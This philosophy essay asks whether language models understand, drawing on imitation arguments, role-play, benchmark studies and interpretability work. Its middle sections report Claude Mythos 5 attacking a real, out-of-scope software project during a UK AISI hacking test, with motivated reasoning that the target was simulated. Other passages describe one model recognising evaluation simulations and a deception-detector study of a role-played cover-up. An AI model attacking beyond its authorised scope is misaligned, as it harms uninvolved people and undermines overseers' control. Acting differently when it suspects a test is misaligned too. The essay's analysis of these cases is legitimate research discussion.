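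The argument from imitation extends less easily to the other things people do with signals. A machine can easily express pain without feeling it, as the training robot shows. Following an instruction correctly without understanding it is harder, because the result has to fit the instruction and not just look convincing. If a foreman asks for the third pallet from the left to go behind the blue van, that particular pallet has to end up there.

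A related distinction is between a simulation and a replica. Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, objects that Birch does not adequately separate the two when he takes the future possibility of AI sentience seriously. Searle's example is that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. But some simulations also produce what they simulate. For example, a program that perfectly simulates someone adding 68 and 57 also produces the sum. Much of the disagreement between the two readings of the behavioural criterion is about whether understanding is more like the storm or the sum.

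### When imitation takes the real ability

Premise 2 is most plausible for familiar signals. A system may need the relevant ability to respond to unfamiliar ones as someone who understands would. Suppose a lifeguard announces that from noon the danger flag will be purple, except on the north beach, where purple means that lost children are waiting at the kiosk. At one o'clock, a parent asks whether her son can swim off the north beach under a purple flag. The right answer is that the flag there doesn't indicate whether he can. This question probably doesn't appear in any earlier text, so a system that reliably handles such cases has to keep track of the time, the place and the exception somehow.

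Schwitzgebel and Pober accept a version of this reply. They say Block's list machine could never evolve, because the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. A sufficiently demanding receiver could force a mimic to acquire the feature it was imitating. But they doubt whether people are demanding enough, since a toy that says "hello" delights us and language models sometimes fool us easily. This is a good reason to distrust a pleasant chat as a test, but a much weaker reason to distrust a test that doesn't depend on an easily charmed judge, such as one with answers that a computer can check.

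To continue with the invented figures, a model that doesn't understand flags might have an 80% chance of explaining the red one but only a 10% chance of dealing with the purple one. If a model that understands has a 70% chance with the purple one, a correct answer there multiplies the odds that the model understands by 7 and raises our confidence from 50% to about 88%. The argument from imitation is therefore more a guide to which evidence to collect than a reason to give up on evidence from behaviour.

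The writer Andy Masley thinks that most people who deny that AI can think really have new cases in mind. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), he makes two claims. The first is that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, he says, the kind they need is "access consciousness", meaning that information is available to many parts of a mind at once, and current models can replicate the relevant aspects of it. The second is that current models seem to have the qualities necessary and sufficient for real understanding. He doesn't argue that there is anything it is like to be a model, or that models can do all the thinking that people do.

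He argues that the dispute is not just about words, because people who say that a model can't really think tend to infer that it will discover nothing new, can't plan, and will fail whenever it has to reason about an unfamiliar situation. These predictions can turn out wrong. This is a strong reply to anyone who calls models mere imitators and expects them to fail outside their training. It doesn't answer someone like Strawson, whose requirement of experience predicts no particular failure.

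It can also be hard to show that a case is new. Andrews and Birch pointed out that their own essay would soon be in the training data of language models, along with other discussions of what a machine with feelings might say. Any published test of understanding, including the purple flag, becomes less reliable for the same reason.

### What the argument leaves alone

Masley observes that before there were machines, only people and some animals lifted things, yet nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts a pallet. The forklift really does lift it, rather than mimic lifting, because lifting a thing consists in getting it off the ground. On the constitutive reading, understanding likewise consists in having the whole pattern of dispositions. A system with that pattern therefore understands, even if it acquired those dispositions by imitating people.

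The argument from imitation doesn't refute the constitutive reading. Schwitzgebel and Pober say their argument is about what we are justified in believing, and they stay neutral on whether a system's history helps determine if it is conscious. A critic would still need a case like Block's list machine to refute the constitutive reading.

The argument does make the constitutive reading harder to apply. When a child explains the red flag correctly, we assume that she would also stay out of the water, warn her brother and notice if the lifeguards took the flag down, because in children these things usually go together. A model might produce the explanation without having the other dispositions. A defender of the constitutive reading therefore has to test many more of the dispositions separately, though he doesn't have to look for anything beyond them.

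Imitation weakens the case for understanding more on the evidential reading, and some philosophers think the resulting doubt must extend to other people. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that our everyday confidence that other people are conscious rests on behaviour and interaction. It concludes that if we stay agnostic about a machine whose behaviour is indistinguishable from theirs, consistency requires us to be agnostic about them too, unless we appeal to something outside the interaction, which the paper equates with metaphysical commitments.

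An agent's history lies outside the interaction, but it isn't metaphysical. Suppose two students hand in identical perfect exams, and we then learn that one of them had the answer sheet the night before. His exam is now weaker evidence that he knows the subject, though he may know it as well as the other student does. We can see this without a theory of the mind, and the other student's exam still counts as evidence. The sensible next step is to give the student who had the answers a different exam.

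### Which system are we testing?

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which we can identify the system that is supposed to understand, although so far "the model" has sounded like one agent with one set of dispositions. A base system is a general technique or architecture, such as language models as a class. A trained system is a particular model after training, with its internal settings frozen. An embedded system is a trained system with resources it uses as it runs, such as the internet, software tools or a person's instructions. A distributed system combines the trained system with those resources, so the understanding may belong to the whole and to none of its parts.

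Suppose someone tells a model that a whistle now means stop. If a whistle sounds later and the announcement is still in the text the model is processing, the model will probably stop. In a new conversation without the announcement, it won't. The embedded system, meaning the model together with that text, understands the whistle, whereas the trained system understands only announcements about whistles. Similarly, a visitor who can follow any briefing doesn't know the local code until somebody briefs him. The question "Does the model understand the whistle?" is therefore incomplete until we specify which system we mean.

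A language model keeps no record from one exchange to the next unless someone supplies it again. The same prompt can produce different outputs, small changes of wording can produce very different ones, and several agents can run on one model at once. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) take these facts to be a serious problem and conclude that an agent built on a language model is hard to identify or to recognise as the same agent later. (This is not the Bennett who wrote about bees.)

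Some of this is compatible with the behavioural criterion. An occasional odd output doesn't matter if the system responds appropriately most of the time, and an agent that exists for only an hour can still understand what someone says to it in that time. Sensitivity to wording is harder to reconcile with the criterion. If a system stops at "Stop the crane!" but not at "Crane, stop!", it has at best a fragile grasp of the order, and we would want to know how common such gaps are.

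### Playing a part

Dispositions that change with the prompt also make it hard to tell what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) met this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, when they considered how to test a method for detecting deliberate deception by AI systems. Such a test requires examples in which researchers are sure that a model was deceiving someone, so they need to know what it believed and wanted.

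In one existing test, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The agent has reason to hide a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, said that everything was secure, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. This looks more like writing fiction than trying to deceive someone. When the researchers followed prompts from the same collection by telling the model it could stop role-playing and asking it about itself, it almost always went back to identifying as Gemini.

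When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, so they doubt that Gemini was simply following instructions and suggest that the first prompt changed what it believed about itself. But a model that has changed its mind can give the same answer to a question as one that is playing a part.

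Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually guess an animal's goal. A dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour around a cupboard where it thinks the food is. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. A model that only converses also gives us no actions to compare with its words. It can contradict itself, but we can't observe it saying that a cupboard is empty and then searching there for food.

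Now suppose that a developer connects a model to a crane and tells it to play Ron, an operator who never does what the foreman says. The foreman types "Stop the crane!" and the model keeps lifting, adding a remark from Ron about the foreman's mother. Whether this counts against its understanding depends on which system we mean:

| System | What we would test | What the criterion implies |
|---|---|---|
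| Language models in general | What models of this kind are disposed to do | Nothing follows from one model playing Ron |
| The trained model | What it does with and without the instruction to play Ron | It understands if it reliably stops when it isn't playing Ron and has no other reason to carry on |
| The model with the instruction in place | What it does as Ron when other people give the order, or other orders come | It understands if Ron stops for the site manager, whom he likes |
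| The model together with the people on the site | What the whole arrangement does | It may understand even if Ron doesn't stop, provided that someone then cuts the power |

For the trained model, the instruction to play Ron works as an overriding reason, so the criterion excuses the failure. Keshet would deny that the model has reasons, but the criterion also excuses the failure if we treat the instruction as interference, like a cramp. We can test the excuse in the usual way, by checking whether the model also keeps lifting when nobody has mentioned Ron. If it does, the role wasn't what stopped it from responding.

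If we count the instruction as part of the system, Ron's defiance is part of him rather than something that happens to him from outside. It is more like the lactase that Jim's body makes, which helps determine what Jim is disposed to do. We then can't remove the instruction to see what Ron would do without it, because the remaining system would not be Ron. We can still vary everything else, which is why the site manager is useful.

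A model may understand something that the character it plays does not. Suppose a developer asks the model to play a sailor who speaks no English, and the model has him look blank at "Stop the crane!" The sailor doesn't understand the order, but the model probably does, since it has to recognise the order as English to portray him as not understanding it. The same can happen without an assigned role, because a model that has only learned to continue text should continue a confused person's message confusedly. Imitation can therefore hide understanding as well as fake it, so a wrong answer from an imitator, like a right one, is weaker evidence of what it understands than the same answer from a child.

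The foreman could type that a man is really hanging from the hook and that this is not part of the game. If the model keeps lifting, it may not have understood, or it may have put the role ahead of the man's safety. It may also have treated the message as part of the story, since characters in stories often say such things. What the model does with the controls would be better evidence of understanding than anything it writes as Ron. For example, it could bring the load safely to a halt while still having Ron swear at the foreman.

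## What tests and internal studies of language models show

A foreman who compared Ron's remarks with the crane's movements might draw different conclusions from each. Researchers have recently made similar comparisons with real models, checking what a model says about a concept, a wall or a possible victim against what it then does. Others have looked inside the networks to find out what produces the responses.

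### Defining a concept and using it

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. But when researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when they asked whether those words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

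They begin by explaining why exams work on people. Nobody can test a student on every possible haiku, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal her mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people have, including mistaken ones. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any f in F that agrees with f* on all of them is f*. A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on the keystone but differs from it somewhere else. An exam designed for people is therefore guaranteed to test models' understanding only if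 models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how often each model failed to use a concept that it had defined correctly:

| Task | Average failure rate | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
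| Say whether something is an example of the concept (1 = guessing) | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The first row is on a different scale from the others. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got a little over a quarter of these questions wrong.

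Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that people might do no better by giving examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Scores for people on the same questions would be more convincing, particularly for the psychological biases. Some of the material on biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and competent judges could disagree about whether a post shows a particular bias.

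The evidence against the models is itself behavioural, although the title suggests an attack on behaviour as a guide to understanding. Because these models responded incorrectly, they are not a counterexample to the constitutive reading of the behavioural criterion, which implies that their understanding was at best partial. The study does give reason to doubt a shortcut people take in applying the criterion, inferring the whole pattern of dispositions from a good definition. Even when the researchers also required several correct answers about examples before crediting a model with a concept, its performance on further examples improved only a little.

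Not every failure in the table shows a lack of understanding. Someone can understand the request "Write a Shakespearean sonnet" and still write a bad one, because writing sonnets is hard. GPT-4o's rhymes may have failed for the same reason, since it correctly identified them as wrong. A wrong answer about whether something is an example of a concept is harder to explain this way, because answering takes little skill beyond applying the concept.

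The researchers also had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random answers, GPT-4o scored 0.64, Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two worst models at editing. A model that is consistently wrong has a definite disposition that doesn't match the practice, like the newcomer to Boston who has the lantern code backwards. If a model rejects its own examples about as often as chance would predict, it has no settled disposition to compare with the practice.

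All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail. The argument about exams still applies to any model that can fail in ways people don't.

A model's explanations, like its definitions, can be a poor guide to its actions. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) and adjust the settings that control how a machine-learning system trains. In one of these domains, where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other, where they could observe much more, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The total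 swing of 61 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91, and it comes from only two domains.

Chacón Sartori concludes that neither success nor correct explanation is enough for understanding, and that an agent must also act on the basis of its explanation. This is plausible for understanding *why* a setting works, but too strong for understanding signals. The cautious swimmer can understand the red flag while being wrong about what makes the water dangerous.

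### Walking into a wall

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a model that sometimes seemed to know more than its actions showed. The model, OpenAI's fairly small, open-weight gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it received the whole grid, wrote out some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, containing 3,194 decisions.

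A bad move might come from a false belief about the grid, from odd preferences, or from a failure to act on sound beliefs and preferences. To tell these causes apart, the researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small separate programs trained to read a fact, such as the agent's position, from a network's internal activity. They estimated its preferences by finding the values that best explained its moves.

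Let V(s, a) be the estimated value to the model of the place where move a leads from state s, and let E[…] be the average over the states the model might be in, weighted by how strongly it seems to believe in each. If the model makes move a, and each maximum is over the four possible moves a′, then:

- belief-action gap = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]
- value of perfect information = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]
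- expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

For example, a swimmer in sea mist is 80% sure that the flag is red. Staying out is worth 10 to her if it is red and 4 if it is green, while swimming is worth 0 if it is red and 10 if it is green. Staying out therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and swimming has an expected value of 2. If she could see the flag clearly, she would always get 10. If she swims, her expected regret is therefore 10 − 2 = 8. Of this, 8.8 − 2 = 6.8 is the belief-action gap, which is the expected value she loses by not choosing the best option given her beliefs. The other 1.2 is the value of seeing the flag clearly.

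Okcu and colleagues compared the moves that the model made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to choose straight away:

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by over 40%, but total regret fell much less because the value of better information rose. After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs better, but those beliefs were vaguer. On unfamiliar states, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

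These figures depend on the estimated preferences, which seem shaky. After the model reasoned, they predicted 45.2% of its moves on unfamiliar states, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the estimates are wrong, a move that suits the model's actual aims can look like a failure to act on its beliefs. The researchers need to know what the model wants before they can say whether it acted on what it believed, which is close to the difficulty that Chisholm and Geach raised. Reading the beliefs from inside the network helps with half of this problem, but the researchers still infer the preferences from behaviour.

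Three bad moves are easier to interpret. In each, the model tried to walk into a wall, although it answered correctly when the researchers asked whether that direction was blocked. Three cases are very few, and because the questions came in a separate run, the model may not have used the information when it chose its move. The researchers also made the model pick a move at many points during its reasoning and, at some of these points, asked it six questions about its surroundings. In 161 instances its choice changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct.

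There is no obvious overriding reason to walk into a wall. A defender of the behavioural criterion could treat the model's moves into walls as slips, since a disposition to respond appropriately needn't be perfect, and people who know the way to the kitchen occasionally walk into the door frame. That seems right if the slips are rare. If the model regularly answered questions about walls correctly but ignored walls when it moved, the criterion would imply that it understood the questions but not the grid as a guide to moving. That description is more useful than saying only that the model did or didn't understand.

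The researchers also altered the model's reasoning by adding a sentence stating that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched whenever it had been less than 70% confident in its original choice, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when it had been at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than 10% of cases. Following the added sentence isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model may have some reason to trust what appears in its own reasoning. But the model could check the sentence against the grid, and if it so readily follows the sentence instead, it has at best a weak disposition to act on the grid.

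### A harm the model could describe

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. According to AISI (2026), the attack did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in only nine of 43 runs.

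Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They gave the model more and more information that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The attack rate didn't fall, even though the model, when asked separately, increasingly often answered that attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models they compared showed some mismatch of this kind.

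In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity to a reason without reactivity. The model may have understood that the target was real and carried on because it gave more weight to completing the task. By the behavioural criterion, the aim of completing the task would then count as an overriding reason, and the model would count as having understood. That would not excuse its behaviour, just as understanding a "Private" sign does not excuse a burglar.

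A sceptic could say that the model's answers show very little. Its developers trained it on human text and rewarded it for good answers to questions about harm, so by the argument from mimicry we should expect a good answer whether or not the model understood anything about this target. On this view, the attacks are the better evidence, and they suggest that the information made no difference.

The model's written reasoning during its attacks partly answers the sceptic. It often wrote that the target was simulated, and gave bad arguments for this. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this was "motivated reasoning", in which the model reached the conclusion that would let it continue. Similarly, a swimmer who badly wants to go in may tell herself that the lifeguards have forgotten to take the red flag down. She needs this excuse only because she understands the flag, whereas the tourist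 needs none. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack also stopped the model in most runs, so it could sometimes act on what it read about the target.

But in many runs the models attacked without considering harm to real people. They gave no excuse in those runs, and were more like a swimmer who never looks at the flagpole but could tell you what the flag means if you asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have shaped the models' answers to direct questions more successfully than their conduct during long, difficult tasks. This is comparable to Hurley's "islands of practical rationality". The reason may be available to the model when it answers questions but not when it works on a task, in which case its understanding doesn't extend to those tasks, where it matters most.

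A version of the test with the tourist and the fish could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could give the model a harmless way to complete the task that was as easy as the attack. If its aim of completing the task had been outweighing its concern for a real person, the model should now attack real targets less often than simulated ones. If it attacked both equally often, we would have good grounds for saying that it didn't treat the fact that a target was real as a reason. This matters in practice because clearer warnings may help a model that hasn't taken in that its target is real, but they won't do much for one whose aim of completing the task outweighs its concern.

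All such replays have the weakness that the target really is simulated. A model that says the target is simulated is therefore right, even if its arguments are bad. A model that holds back may do so only because it suspects a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

### Finding a feature and changing it

Tests of behaviour leave open what the network was doing when it gave its answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, bring together work that tries to find out. They start from the idea that understanding is a matter of grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds:

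- Conceptual understanding connects the many ways in which one thing can appear, such as its names and descriptions.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, and may keep track of those facts as they change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

The first kind depends on what researchers call features. The activity in one layer of a network is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in this space that the network has learned to use to represent a particular thing. The further the point lies in the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the more strongly the network represents its input as being about the bridge.

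Anthropic's researchers found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. Because a feature can track the bridge without affecting what the model does, the researchers tested its effect by fixing it at ten times its normal maximum. The model began steering conversations on any topic towards the bridge, and when someone asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

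When the researchers changed this one feature, it affected conversations about everything, unlike an entry in Block's list. This seems to meet the condition that an agent's responses come from internal states that it reuses wherever they are relevant. The example is a little crude, though, because turning a feature up far beyond its normal range shows that it can affect the output, but not that the network normally uses it well.

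Othello-GPT is a more precise example. Researchers trained this network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The network learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even when the researchers withheld a quarter of all possible games from its training.

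Probes could read the state of every square from the network's internal activity with very few errors. Researchers then changed the internal record of a square, for example by switching a disc from black to white, and the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is much better evidence than a model that keeps talking about a bridge, because the new responses were appropriate to the board the network now represented.

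The intervention matters because a probe can find information in a network without showing that the information guides what the network does. Okcu and colleagues found a place in gpt-oss-20b from which they could read how decided the model was about its next move. When they pushed the activity there in the direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move 3.6% of the time, exactly as often as when they pushed it in a random direction. They point out that other interventions might have worked.

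### From a table to a rule

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add on a circle of 113 numbers, much as we add hours on a clock. There, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full circle plus 13. Researchers trained the network on some of the possible sums and kept others for testing. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, which suggests that it had memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden shift from memorised cases to a general rule "grokking".

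When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation. The number a becomes an angle of 360° × a/113, and to add b the network turns further by the angle for b. It does this with the standard formulas for combining angles, such as:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

A full turn leads back to the start, so the network never has to subtract 113. With only one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score almost as well as the right answer, because the cosine is nearly flat around its peak. The network therefore uses five circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

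The change was more gradual than the jump in test scores. The researchers disabled the parts of the network that carried out the rotations to see how well it did from memory, then disabled everything else to see how well the rotations did alone. The rule had formed while the network still relied on its memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped only when those answers faded. They faded because training penalised large connection strengths, and this penalty favoured one compact rule over thousands of separate answers.

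In terms of Chen and colleagues' example, the network began as something like LOOK-UP and became something like EQUATION. It answered the training questions equally well before and after the change, and only its answers to the unseen sums differed.

### Shortcuts that persist

A network sometimes keeps cruder methods alongside more sophisticated ones. Beckmann and Queloz report that language models memorise passages word for word, track which words tend to follow which, and use rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game. The researchers guess that simpler rules of thumb take less computation at that stage, when few legal moves remain.

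Beckmann and Queloz therefore advise asking which mechanism handles a particular task, rather than whether language models as a class understand. This fits the behavioural results fairly well. A model's definition of a sonnet may sometimes conflict with its judgement of whether a given poem is one because different mechanisms produce the two answers. This explanation is only a conjecture about the models Mancoridis and colleagues tested, since nobody can tell from a wrong answer alone which mechanism produced it.

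### Can internal evidence overrule behaviour?

On the constitutive reading as originally stated, if a network has all the right dispositions, no internal evidence could show that it fails to understand. Such evidence could only explain how it came to have those dispositions. If we add the condition about reusable states, internal evidence can sometimes outweigh behavioural evidence, as in the case of the addition network. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so a network could easily memorise them all and give exactly the same answers as the network with the rotations. Only examining the two networks would show that one uses a rule and the other a table. With the added condition, only the network using the rule would understand this kind of addition.

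This is possible because the domain is so small. When a system responds well over a conversation too long and varied for any table, we would mostly learn from inspecting it how it does so. Failing to find the expected structure would be weak evidence against it. The first researchers to study Othello-GPT had high error rates when they used simple probes to look for a representation of the board. More complex probes then worked, and later researchers found that simple probes also worked when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Someone relying on the first result alone might have concluded that the network kept no record of the board, even though its moves were almost always legal.

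Internal structure can't make up for persistent failure either. If gpt-oss-20b kept walking into walls, a clear internal map of the walls wouldn't show that it understood the grid. Similarly, the man in Chen and colleagues' example has encoded the law of gravitation, but that doesn't show he understands it, because he commonly misapplies it. Finding the map would still be useful, because engineers would then know to work on how the model uses the information instead of how it reads the grid.

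Internal evidence seems most useful for predicting behaviour that nobody has observed yet. We can judge from a glass's structure that it is fragile, without breaking it. Similarly, a network's internal workings are evidence of its dispositions, even for someone who thinks that understanding consists only of such dispositions. Suppose an engineer finds that the model operating the crane stops at shouted orders only because it has learned to react to loud voices. She then has good reason to expect it to ignore a quiet "Stop the crane!", and she can test this with an empty hook.
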